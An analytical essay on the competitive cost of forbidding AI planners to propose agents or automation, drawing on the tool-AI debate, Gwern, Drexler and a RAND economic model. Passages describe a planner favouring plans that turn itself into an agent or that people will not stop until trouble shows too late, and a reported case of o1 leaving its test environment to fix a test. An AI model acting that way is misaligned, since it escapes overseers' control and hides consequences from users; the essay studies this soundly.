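# The competitive cost of forbidding AI planners to build agents and automation

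## What the rule would forbid and why anyone proposed it

An AI planner is an AI system that receives a goal and returns a plan for people or other software to carry out. A hospital, for example, might ask one how to reduce a waiting list. Some plans only list things for people to do, but others include something to build, such as a program that runs every night or a second AI system that does part of the work from then on. A proposed safety rule would forbid planners from including such programs or AI systems in their plans.

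A company or government that forbids its AI planners to build agents and automation may lose ground to others that do not, because automation is often the most valuable part of a plan. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, so any estimate of the disadvantage has to rely on evidence from related cases. The reasoning behind the rule goes back to a debate between 2011 and 2014 about whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe. The participants discussed hypothetical systems and did not measure anything.

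### Terms, and three forms of the rule

An autonomous component is any part of a plan that keeps running or acting without a person at each step. It may be a script, a program that follows fixed instructions, such as a nightly job that copies files to a backup disk. Or it may be an agent, an AI system that chooses and takes its own steps toward a goal. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper, describes agents as reasoning and adapting while they act, and locates the danger in long sequences of actions. Developers can spot and exclude a single harmful action, but nobody can be certain that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe. An agent may also create subagents, further agents that each receive part of its task, so a plan that lists one agent can end with many at work.

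The line between a script and an agent is blurry. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014), the blog post that makes the central argument for the rule, one reader denied that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and another recalled that a leading AI textbook uses it as an example of one. A workable test for the rule is whether the program chooses its next step based on what it observes. A program that dials the numbers on a list in order is a script, even if it runs for years, while one that listens to the person who answers and decides what to offer them is an agent.

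The rule has three versions, each stricter than the last. Under an ask-first rule, the planner may include agents only when the user explicitly asks for them. OpenAI has applied a rule of this kind to its coding agent Codex. Under an agent ban, the planner may propose scripts but never agents, even if the user asks for them. An automation ban forbids both scripts and agents.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

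Tool AI is AI that only informs or advises, while people decide and act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out the idea in a published email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). They were debating the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of very capable AI. Karnofsky thought its staff had assumed without argument that such an AI would be an agent.

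Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, reposted in part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps to illustrate the difference between a tool and an agent. The software considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice, and the software does not move the car. More generally, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. The agent then executes A. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so they can write a program that displays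 the results without acting on them.

Karnofsky had sketched this design in the emails as a few lines of code. The program goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome against what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. He expected a general AI of this design to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. He saw no reason to fear deception from it, since no line of the program tells it to bring about what the user wants.

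Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed with Karnofsky. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that people often cannot check the advice they receive. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, humans may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. He also disputed that software normally just gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples also suggest how much an automation ban would forbid if read strictly.

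The proposal has a more direct gap, which Karnofsky described himself. His imagined system could not rewrite its own code or build another AI, but it could *suggest* doing either. Separating advice from execution determines who acts but does not limit what the advice contains, so a user who follows a suggestion to build an agent ends up with an agent. The rule addresses this gap by forbidding such suggestions.

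Tallinn found an even shorter route, which is to connect the adviser to a "trivial" master program that queries it for the best next action, carries out the answer and repeats. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably work, but thought people would not attach an adviser to anything that acts until they were very confident that doing so was safe. Tallinn's loop is the best reason to consider banning scripts as well as agents. A few lines of fixed instructions are harmless alone, but if one line calls a capable AI and another executes the reply, the script and the AI together make an agent, which a ban on agents would miss if each part were judged separately.

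Karnofsky later lost much of his confidence in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew his earlier guess that the distinction between tools and agents probably explained why AI experts were unworried. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but with a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, AI companies are now trying to build agents because their users want them. Karnofsky had expected advisers to be the default, whereas the rule would have to restrain developers who can already supply agents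 and want to.

### How a harmless request can yield an agent

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why a planner would propose an agent to someone who only wanted an ordinary result.

Suppose a tool AI is asked to find the best plan for some goal. A realistic plan must stay within the resources of whoever controls the AI, such as their energy, money and social influence, and the best plans use these resources most effectively. One of the resources is the AI itself, which is unusually good at getting things done. Armstrong therefore concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

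The "want" in his title is a figure of speech, since the argument doesn't require the AI to have wishes. It requires a ranking of plans and a capable AI among the available means. As one commenter replied, the system might list plans by quality, with "use this software as an agent" at the top.

The plan could also be less direct. It could be long and complicated, and turn the AI into an agent as a side effect or copy its software into an agent's design. It could even get people to keep coming back for advice and always follow it, which Armstrong counted as an indirect form of the same thing. He had made a similar point two years earlier in *Tools versus agents* (2012), where the top plans include creating a new AI with suitable motivations. That post adds that a plan people would stop halfway through fails to reach its goal and so ranks low. The search therefore favors plans that nobody will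 stop, either because they are good or because the trouble shows too late. The user judges the plan from a summary. The actual plan may be a series of commands to type, so whether anyone notices the agent in it depends on how well the summary describes it.

One commenter on the 2014 post objected that tools are passive and do nothing by default. The commenter argued that a tool told to do some finite task *x* and stop would not create subagents with the goal *x*, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that stopping the current computation is different from making sure that the tool's hardware and software have little effect afterwards. A tool ordered to propose one plan and then halt may obey and still leave the user with a plan that makes the tool an agent.

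The commenter still objected that people ask bounded questions and get bounded answers every day. Google Maps, for example, does not send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. The other side answered that the makers of Google Maps have narrowed the search in advance, so the program looks only for legal routes by road. Nobody has done that work for a general planner, and doing it safely is the hard part. Researchers call one version of the problem "low impact", which means getting an AI to finish a task without large side effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates it with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who asks for a full cauldron and gets an army of self-copying broomsticks that keep pouring water.

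Armstrong is right on the narrow point, since "and stop" plainly restricts the planner, not the plan it produces. But the objector is right that the problem does not arise when the range of possible answers is small, as it is for most questions people put to software. Armstrong also claimed less than his title suggests. He told another critic that it is easy to set up a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the real question, which he left for later work, is how far the toy case generalises.

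The rule can be seen as a crude way of narrowing the search by hand. It excludes one recognisable class of plans rather than trying to define low impact. It is meant first to keep people from starting a new decision-maker by approving a plan for an ordinary goal. It is also meant to stop an AI system from using its own advice to gain a way of acting in the world, whether through a copy of itself or through another system it has designed.

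### What the rule takes away: a clinic

The usefulness loss is the value of the best unrestricted plan minus the value of the best plan the rule allows. Write *S* for the set of all feasible plans, *F* for the plans the rule forbids, and *V* for the value of a plan to the user:

loss = (highest *V* in *S*) − (highest *V* in *S* without *F*)

If the best plan contains nothing forbidden, the loss is zero, however strict the rule. The loss from the automation ban is always at least as large as the loss from the agent ban, because the automation ban forbids everything the agent ban does and more. The loss from the ask-first rule is never larger than the loss from the agent ban, because at worst the user does not ask and the two losses are equal.

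A hypothetical clinic has 2,000 appointments a week, and too many patients miss them. Staff phone every patient beforehand, which at 3 minutes a call takes 100 hours a week. The manager asks a planner for a way to reduce missed appointments without using more staff time, and doesn't mention software.

Suppose a script could take over 80 of the 100 hours by sending each patient a message and recording a yes or no. The other 400 patients need a conversation because they want a different day or have a question about their treatment. Those calls fill the remaining 20 hours, and an agent could handle them too. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every plan prevents the same number of missed appointments, so the plans differ only in the staff time they free.

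| Rule | Best plan left to the clinic | Staff hours on calls each week | Usefulness loss, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | An agent contacts all patients and rebooks them | 0 | 0 |
| Ask-first rule, manager asks for an agent | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Ask-first rule, manager does not ask | A script sends the messages; staff make 400 calls | 20 | 20 |
| Agent ban | The same | 20 | 20 |
| Automation ban | Staff make all 2,000 calls | 100 | 100 |

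The manager made a harmless request, and the top-ranked plan contains an agent for the reason Armstrong gave. That agent might worry someone because it has the appointment book, a phone line and the goal of reducing missed appointments, and it could reach that goal by no longer offering appointments to patients who often miss them.

The ask-first rows differ only in what the manager happened to say. A manager who has never heard of such agents will not request one, and so bears the same loss as under a ban. Much therefore depends on whether the planner may mention that an agent would help and let the user decide, which the rule's short statement leaves open.

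The last row is a worst case. Even under an automation ban the planner can give advice, and the loss is measured against the best advice it can give. If better wording cut the average call from 3 minutes to 2½, staff would spend about 83 hours on the phone and the loss would fall from 100 hours to 83. Hours are also a rough measure, because an agent costs money to run and will sometimes move the wrong patient's appointment. A proper estimate of its value would subtract both.

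### When a person builds it instead

The rule limits only what the planner may propose, so the clinic may still own automation. A manager who receives the all-staff plan can think of automatic messages and hire a programmer to set them up.

If the programmer needs 40 hours of work spread over two weeks, and the clinic runs 50 weeks a year, the unrestricted plan, in place from the first day, would save 5,000 hours in the first year. Under the automation ban, the programmer's script would save 80 hours a week for 48 weeks, which is 3,840 hours, or 3,800 after subtracting the programmer's time. The rule would therefore leave the clinic 1,200 hours worse off, while comparing only the plans would have put the loss at 5,000. Most of the 1,200 hours is work that only the agent could do, and the clinic could have someone build the agent too.

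People routinely turn tools into agents. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described first building something that answers a question, then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation". Learning to do this without making a mess had taken many errors, and surprises still happened. This is one person's account, but that person's job consists largely of automating things.

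How much of the loss a clinic recovers this way depends on whether someone there thinks of the idea and whether the clinic can afford the programmer. A hospital group with its own software staff would lose little under the rule, while a two-doctor practice might bear nearly all of the loss in the table. Recovery also reduces the safety that the rule was supposed to provide. If a person writes the script, at least someone chose it and understands it. But if a person builds the agent that the planner was forbidden to suggest, the clinic has the agent anyway, and the rule has only ensured that the idea came from a human.

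### Usefulness loss and competitive cost

Competitive cost is the business or national advantage that a party following the rule loses to rivals who do not follow it. It can be much smaller or much larger than the usefulness loss.

Suppose the clinic follows an agent ban and an unrestricted clinic operates across the street. The first clinic spends 20 hours a week on calls that the second does not make. Patients choose a clinic for its doctors and its distance from home, so hardly any of them switch. The usefulness loss is 20 hours a week, but the competitive cost is close to nothing. The competitive cost is much larger for a company that sells reminder services to clinics and follows the rule when its rival does not. It has to charge for 20 hours of staff time that its rival does not need. Clinics see two identical services and buy the cheaper one, so the company loses the whole contract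 over a fifth of the work. The firm that sells the planner faces a similar risk if managers learn that a competitor's planner will propose the agent.

If both reminder companies had to follow the rule, each would still spend the 20 hours, but neither would lose customers to the other. A law that binds every company can therefore reduce usefulness as much as one company's promise does, but at a much lower competitive cost, at least until a rival appears that the law doesn't cover.

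In 2011, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether groups running rival systems would face enormous strategic pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but did not think it mattered much, because he expected that the first reckless person to switch such a system on would probably win, whether or not the system modified itself. Others took the pressure more seriously, including the writer Gwern, who gives it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* as a reason to expect that tools will lose to agents.

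## The argument that restricted planners lose to unrestricted ones

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes three independent claims. Agents save the time people spend approving and carrying out each step. They also become better at drawing conclusions from data, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. And since an agent can always behave like a tool, it should never do worse than one.

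Gwern argued against a ban on agency itself, under which an AI could only answer questions and people would do everything else. A rule that restricts only what the returned plan contains is narrower, because the planner may still search the web, run calculations or test its own programs while it works. Parts of Gwern's argument therefore do not apply to this rule.

### Slow human steps

The economic part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. It gives the most that a whole process can gain when only part of it gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes into the improved part, and *s* the factor by which that part speeds up. Then

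overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the share of the original time that stays the same, and *p*/*s* is the time the accelerated part still takes. Even if *s* is infinite, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Removing a step that takes 10% of the time makes the process only about 11% faster. If a person who checks a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed. Gwern concludes that no profitable high-frequency trading firm can have many people in the process. People then struggle to step in when something goes wrong, which is why Gwern was not surprised by the runaway losses at the trading firm Knight Capital.

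The clinic from the earlier example spends 100 hours a week on phone calls. Suppose the same staff also spend 25 hours a week on work that only people can do, such as judging which patients are urgent. An agent that takes over every call cuts their workload from 125 hours to 25 at best, a 5-fold reduction. A script still leaves them 20 hours of calls, so it cuts the workload to 45 hours, a reduction of about 2.8-fold. Under an automation ban, the workload stays at 125 hours unless the planner finds a better way to make the calls.

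These ratios depend heavily on how much work only people can do:

| Hours only people can do | Saving with an agent | Saving with a script | Saving under an automation ban | Script hours ÷ agent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21-fold | 4.2-fold | none | 5 |
| 25 | 5-fold | 2.8-fold | none | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | none | 1.1 |

In every row, the agent saves 20 hours more than the script. A clinic with a fixed number of patients will mostly care about those 20 hours. A company that sells the service to thousands of clinics will care about the ratio of hours, because it determines how many clinics each employee can serve. If other improvements cut the human work that remains with the agent from 25 hours to 5, the company's disadvantage under an agent ban grows from 1.8-fold to 5-fold. That fits Gwern's remark that replacing the person becomes more worthwhile as the AI gets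 better, even if the replacement is worse in some respects.

A script runs as fast as an agent and usually faster, so an agent ban causes delay only where a step needs judgement and a person has to supply it. Most of Gwern's point about trading speed is therefore an argument against the automation ban.

People can also go from slowing a process down to making it worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the players, not all of them grandmasters, left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing player had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings in advance. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner,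 so programs could improve at it faster than at running a clinic. But the example suggests that the loss of usefulness from an agent ban will grow over time, because the best plan without agents may barely improve while the best plan with them keeps improving.

Gwern expects agents to win unless they are considerably worse, and names some things that could slow or stop them: regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that many systems will fail at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones. The market has so far moved in the direction he expected. According to *45 Thoughts About Agents*, by early 2026 people who discussed their results with the newest models were talking about using them to power agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is good evidence that customers want agents, but weaker evidence that a planner forbidden to suggest agents would lose,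 because these customers were choosing AI that does the work itself, and a company can still sell such a planner alongside an agent.

### Better inference

Gwern gives more weight to the effect on intelligence. Suppose a program has to find the cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 above which a test result means disease, and each example shows only whether one value lies above or below the cutoff. With examples picked at random, the program needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the cutoff to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it tests the middle of the remaining range, halves the range every time, and needs about 10. In general, choosing examples reduces the number needed from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Gwern cites a result of this form for a toy problem.

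Larger systems show similar gains. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm could learn little about gripping from a record of random movements, because hardly any of them would end in a grip. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Gwern concedes that such methods are harder to build and can need much more computation in training.

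Little of this is a reason to reject a rule about what plans may contain. A developer can train a planner through self-play, let it choose its own data and give it more time on hard requests, and still require it to return a plan that only people carry out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* uses the Rubik's Cube to argue that a planner must be able to do original computer science and write its own code if it is to outdo humanity. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. No human brain could produce those solutions unaided. A rule that restricts only what plans contain would let the planner write the program, run it and return a list of 20 moves, which contains no automation. But if the request is for a way to solve every cube that customers bring in, the best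 plan is the program itself, which an automation ban forbids. The rule is therefore a small handicap for questions with a single answer and a larger one for recurring work. A different rule that also stopped the planner from running code while it thinks would be a much larger handicap.

Gwern's claim also applies when carrying out a plan requires learning something. Suppose the clinic doesn't know which wording of its reminder works best. A program could adjust the mix of messages after every reply, while staff might review the results once a week. Even a very simple program of this kind counts as an agent, so a ban on agents would forbid it.

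Over a longer period, developers who follow the rule may also have less experience to learn from. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses self-driving cars to explain the advantage of pooling experience. A company with *N* cars on the road gathers a given amount of driving experience in 1/*N* of the time that one car would need, and can spread the cost of training over all of them. A car that learned only from its own driving could not compete. Cursor's *Composer*, a product page for a coding model, describes the same practice in software, where the company uses its customers' interactions as reward signals and releases an improved version several times a day. If one firm's planner puts agents into thousands of clinics and a rival's planner puts in none, the first firm can learn much sooner which plans work. It is unknown how large this advantage would be for planning, and the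 rival could recover some of it by collecting reports from staff.

### Why a smaller choice of plans is never better

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that agents never do worse than tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it performs as well as a tool where action is useless and can do better where action helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time left to benefit from its experiments.

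The version for plans needs neither condition. Recall that *S* is the set of all feasible plans, *F* the forbidden ones and *V* the value of a plan to the user. A planner under the rule chooses from *S* without *F*. Call the best plan there *b*. Since *b* also belongs to *S*, the best plan in *S* must be worth at least *V*(*b*):

highest *V* in *S* ≥ highest *V* in *S* without *F*

A restricted planner cannot beat an unrestricted one, but it ties whenever a best plan in *S* contains no forbidden component, which may be most of the time.

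No proof can settle how often a restricted planner ties with an unrestricted one, or how far behind it is when it doesn't, because these are empirical questions. If *q* is the share of requests for which every best plan contains something forbidden, and *g* is the average gap in value on those requests, the average loss per request is *q* × *g*. Suppose each gap is worth 20 hours of staff time. If agents improve the best plan for 5% of requests, a ban on agents loses an average of one hour per request. If they improve it for half of requests, the average loss is ten hours.

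The inequality also compares the best plans that exist, and real planners do not always find them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with route-finding software, which cannot check every route. A fast search method guarantees only that its route is within some known factor of the best one, and a planner for general problems would have no hope of finding the true optimum. Suppose the best plan overall saves 100 hours and the best allowed plan saves 90. With limited time, an unrestricted planner might find only a plan that saves 80, while a restricted planner with fewer plans to consider might find the one that saves 90. The unrestricted planner's developer can mostly fix this by having it search the allowed plans first, then the others, and keep the better result. This takes more computation but removes the restricted planner's advantage.

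Prediction errors are harder to fix because a planner ranks plans by the results it expects. Suppose it builds a booking agent for a clinic, expecting to free 20 hours of staff time a week. If staff then spend 25 hours a week correcting wrong bookings, the clinic would have been 5 hours a week better off under an agent ban. Banning a type of plan that planners tend to overvalue can therefore give users better results. But the benefit lasts only while planners overvalue agents, and developers have a strong incentive to correct that.

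### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a reason to expect restricted planners to reason as well as unrestricted ones. His *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) compares language models to forklifts. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can walk 24 metres with 300 kilograms in under 20 seconds, but Barak driving a forklift would be stronger than she is. That strength belongs to the driver and the machine together, and another driver can use the same machine.

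When Barak wrote, developers spent the vast majority of the computation behind GPT models on predicting how existing text continues. This produces a general problem-solver without goals of its own. Its goals come from its user, which may be a person or an agent made from the same model through instructions or further training. If most of the intelligence comes from this shared base, tools and agents are different ways of using it, each suited to different work, and neither has to be smarter than the other. Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

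Training has changed since then. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made progress from 2018 to 2023 mainly by scaling up text prediction, a million-fold from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4. Developers then turned to training these models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Cursor reports that 85% of the computation behind its Composer 2.5 model went into the training that the company added to an existing open model. This figure covers only one coding model and combines reinforcement learning with other additional training. For the previous version, the added training began with more text prediction, followed by reinforcement learning. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's ability comes from acting, but it does suggest that Barak's "vast majority" no longer holds everywhere.

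This dispute matters less for the rule than it may seem. If Barak is right, a restricted planner can use the same base model as its rivals. If reinforcement learning now supplies much of the ability, the developer can use that too, since the rule applies to the plan and not to the training. But Barak's argument doesn't reduce the delay from slow human steps, so a planner that has to wait for people to read each instruction still loses to one that doesn't.

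However, more reinforcement learning could make the rule harder to enforce. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers cannot make them docile just by wanting them to be. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A company with a planner trained this way would probably have to pay for a separate check for forbidden components.

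### Services instead of one general agent

Drexler disputes that competition calls for very general agents. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit, along with services that develop new services. Customers pay for the tasks, so he argues that a single agent that could do all of them and rewrite itself would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provide. It would also be harder to test, because its parts would not be separate.

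Planning is one of these services. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering design system, one part discusses the request with the customer, another turns it into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. People then decide what to build. He does not count their involvement as a delay, because finding out what they want is part of the job.

Drexler accepts that speed favors AI control in some situations, including missile defence and financial trading. He argues that longer-term strategy is different because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. People can also take their time developing a strategy that includes fast responses. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

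This argument is a good answer to the claim that people must hand over control to stay competitive, but a poor defence of an agent ban. A fast response that people approve in advance is often an autonomous component, which an automation ban would keep out of the plan. Drexler's services also include the development of "useful AI agents with stable, bounded capabilities". If the clinic could have an agent that only rebooked appointments, it would have little reason to want a more general one. An agent ban removes that option, which makes the general agent more attractive.

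Drexler's argument fits a looser rule that would allow agents with bounded tasks and forbid open-ended ones that modify themselves. Such a rule would put the clinic at almost no disadvantage, but it would be hard to apply, since Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects competition to reward appealing advice, even when it is harmful. A planner that follows the looser rule could lose customers to one that promises more.

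### When people build the automation themselves

A company under the rule can still have people build what its planner may not suggest, as the clinic did with its hired programmer. Companies clearly think of some valuable automation without an AI planner suggesting it. Gwern describes how YouTube's engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch. The new system was trained by reinforcement learning and accounted for how each recommendation affected later viewing. The new system's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

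Yudkowsky claimed that most software acts without consulting anyone, which would make this the norm. He argued that people overlook such software because they notice only the small part that interacts with them. Developers consider whether a person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and more often than not they decide it isn't. They keep people involved mainly where software cannot yet do the job. His example was theorem-proving programs, which in 2012 relied on people to suggest a route to the proof.

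If Yudkowsky is right, companies will build the most valuable automation whether or not a planner suggests it, and the rule will put them at less of a disadvantage than a comparison of plans implies. But that reply gets weaker as planners improve. A clinic manager can think of automatic reminders without help, but a planner much better than its users at design will find components that they would not have thought of and could not build from a description of the goal. People would also find those components the hardest to check, so the rule creates the greatest disadvantage in the same cases where there is the most reason to have it.

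Yudkowsky also argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that programmers still have to turn into something exact. The same is true of "do not suggest agents". Under an agent ban, the clinic's planner might recommend a contract with an outside company, which might then use an agent to phone the patients. If the rule allows this, the clinic loses little, but the rule achieves little. If it doesn't, the planner has to rule out every supplier that uses agents, which may soon be most of them. The planner returns the best plan the rule allows, which will often be one that only just passes, so no definition avoids this choice entirely.

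### What better planners give to other people's agents

Another counter-argument is that promoting planners over agents could make later agents more dangerous. Its proponents call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it. Safety researchers once expected the first AI agents to be poor planners, which would have given people time to learn from weak agents before strong ones arrived. If developers instead spend years improving planners that have no goals, the first agents can consult them. Human-level planners would also help agents more than people, who can already plan at that level. One conclusion is that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, roughly the opposite of what the rule's supporters want.

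The argument assumes that someone will build the agents anyway. In *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a short online exchange, one participant calls the conversion of question-answering systems into agents inevitable. The exchange quotes a later post by Drexler, which says that "dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". The other participant replied that this danger exists whatever kind of AI people build first, so it is hardly a reason to stop working on tools. That is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon tools altogether, but it doesn't address the concern of a company deciding whether to accept a competitive disadvantage. The company's restraint improves safety less if others turn equally good planners into agents.

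As of 2026 the overhang is probably small, because companies use the leading models in agents as soon as the models come out. A rule that many companies obeyed could make it larger. If planners improved for five years while few companies used them to design agents, the first company to break the rule would gain much more than it would have after one year, so the temptation to break it would grow. The effect would still be weaker than under a ban on building agents, since companies could go on designing their own. But the rule would not stop a rival's agent from asking a rule-following planner for a plan and carrying it out.

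## Economic models of the loss and of races between developers

If agents make an economy much richer, companies and governments have a strong motive to allow them. Sytsma (2025) estimated the size of that gain in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Other researchers have modelled races in which developers get ahead by taking fewer precautions. None of these models contains a planner or a rule about plans, so they apply to the rule only by analogy, but they help identify what a developer would weigh when deciding whether to keep it.

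### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI can also do people's jobs unaided and increase in number. Both start with the same population, capital and technology, which are based mainly on American data.

Economists describe what an economy can make from its inputs with a production function. Tool World's is

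*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α)

Here *Y* is GDP, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* is the level of technology, which determines how much each worker can produce. The constant α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how strongly output depends on capital. AI helps human researchers find new ideas, which raise *A*, but it does not appear in the formula itself.

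In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

*N* is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Because the formula adds agents to people, an agent in this model can take over any job, which economists call perfect substitution.

If there are as many agents as human workers, and each agent does one person's work, the labour supply doubles. Output rises by only 57%, because the workers and agents share the same machines and buildings. If each agent did the work of ten people, output would be nearly five times its level without agents. These figures include only the immediate effect on production, and most of the growth in Agent World comes later, from agents that multiply and do research.

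### How the agents multiply

The human population grows by 0.7% a year at first and by 0.5% in 2045. The number of agents depends on computing hardware instead:

*N* = χ × (stock of computing hardware)

The factor χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Nobody knows its value, so Sytsma tries values from one agent per 100,000 units to one per 100. In the model, the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on new hardware each year, and hardware gets 15% cheaper annually until it costs 1% of its 2025 price.

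From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to create more agents. Sytsma represents this by letting χ rise from its starting value χ₀ as hardware gets cheaper:

χ = χ₀ × (hardware price in 2025 ÷ hardware price now)^η

The exponent η lies between 0.1 and 1. After ten years, hardware costs about a fifth of what it did in 2025, so the same money buys about five times as much. If η is 1, each unit also runs five times as many agents, so the same money pays for about 25 times as many agents. If η is 0.1, each unit runs only 18% more agents, and nearly all the growth comes from cheaper hardware.

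Agents also work as researchers, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. Sytsma assumes, following earlier research, that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. In Agent World, buying hardware can add researchers, whereas in Tool World their number can grow only as more people become available.

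### The size of the gain

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges. Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%, compared with 1.8% in an economy with no AI. The difference between Agent World and Tool World averaged 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6.

Sytsma's report gives Agent World's GDP in 2045 as about 3.6 times Tool World's in its key findings, roughly three times in its conclusion and nearly four times in its preface. These are averages, and a few runs with explosive growth pull them up. If Agent World grew at its median rate of 4.6% for twenty years and Tool World at its median rate of 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large. That is still a very large difference, and it is a better guide to a typical run.

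Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and had little hardware. Across all runs, the gap depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware could run and how much the economy invested in hardware. Sytsma describes the evidence for the investment range as limited and has no direct evidence for the number of agents per unit.

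Most of the gain appeared in runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers. In those runs, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 exceeded 15, 25 or 30 percentage points, as different parts of the report give different figures. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, the advantage was marginal. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

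The runs don't establish that a partial limit on agents would greatly slow growth, because Sytsma grouped finished runs by their share of agent researchers rather than capping that share in otherwise identical economies. Cheap and productive agents lead to both a high share and fast growth. An economy that had such agents and limited them to half of its researchers might still grow much faster than the economies in which agents stopped at half because they were expensive.

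Sytsma also estimated the value of takeoff coming a year earlier. The median gain was about 60% of a year's GDP today, with a range from 20% to 380% between the 5th and 95th percentiles. At 2025 American GDP, an advance of one month would be worth about $1.4 trillion. But the method counts all growth after takeoff as arriving a year early, including growth unrelated to agents. An economy growing at a steady 2% a year without agents would show a gain of about 20% by the same method, so perhaps a third of the median figure has little to do with agents.

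### How much of this applies to the rule

Sytsma's results are meant as an upper bound on the benefits of agents, and are little help in judging whether agents would be worth having once their risks are counted. In Agent World, researchers have already solved AI safety, no agent causes serious harm, and no mass unemployment or political backlash slows the change. Electricity sets no explicit limit either, although Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

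The size of that bound depends most on the assumption of perfect substitution. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it works alongside people more than it replaces them. If agents still need people for part of the work, the human population limits growth in Agent World too, much as the part of a process that can't be sped up limits its overall speed under Amdahl's law. Tool World is slow by assumption, because its formula has no term for AI labour and a shortage of people therefore limits its growth however good its tools become.

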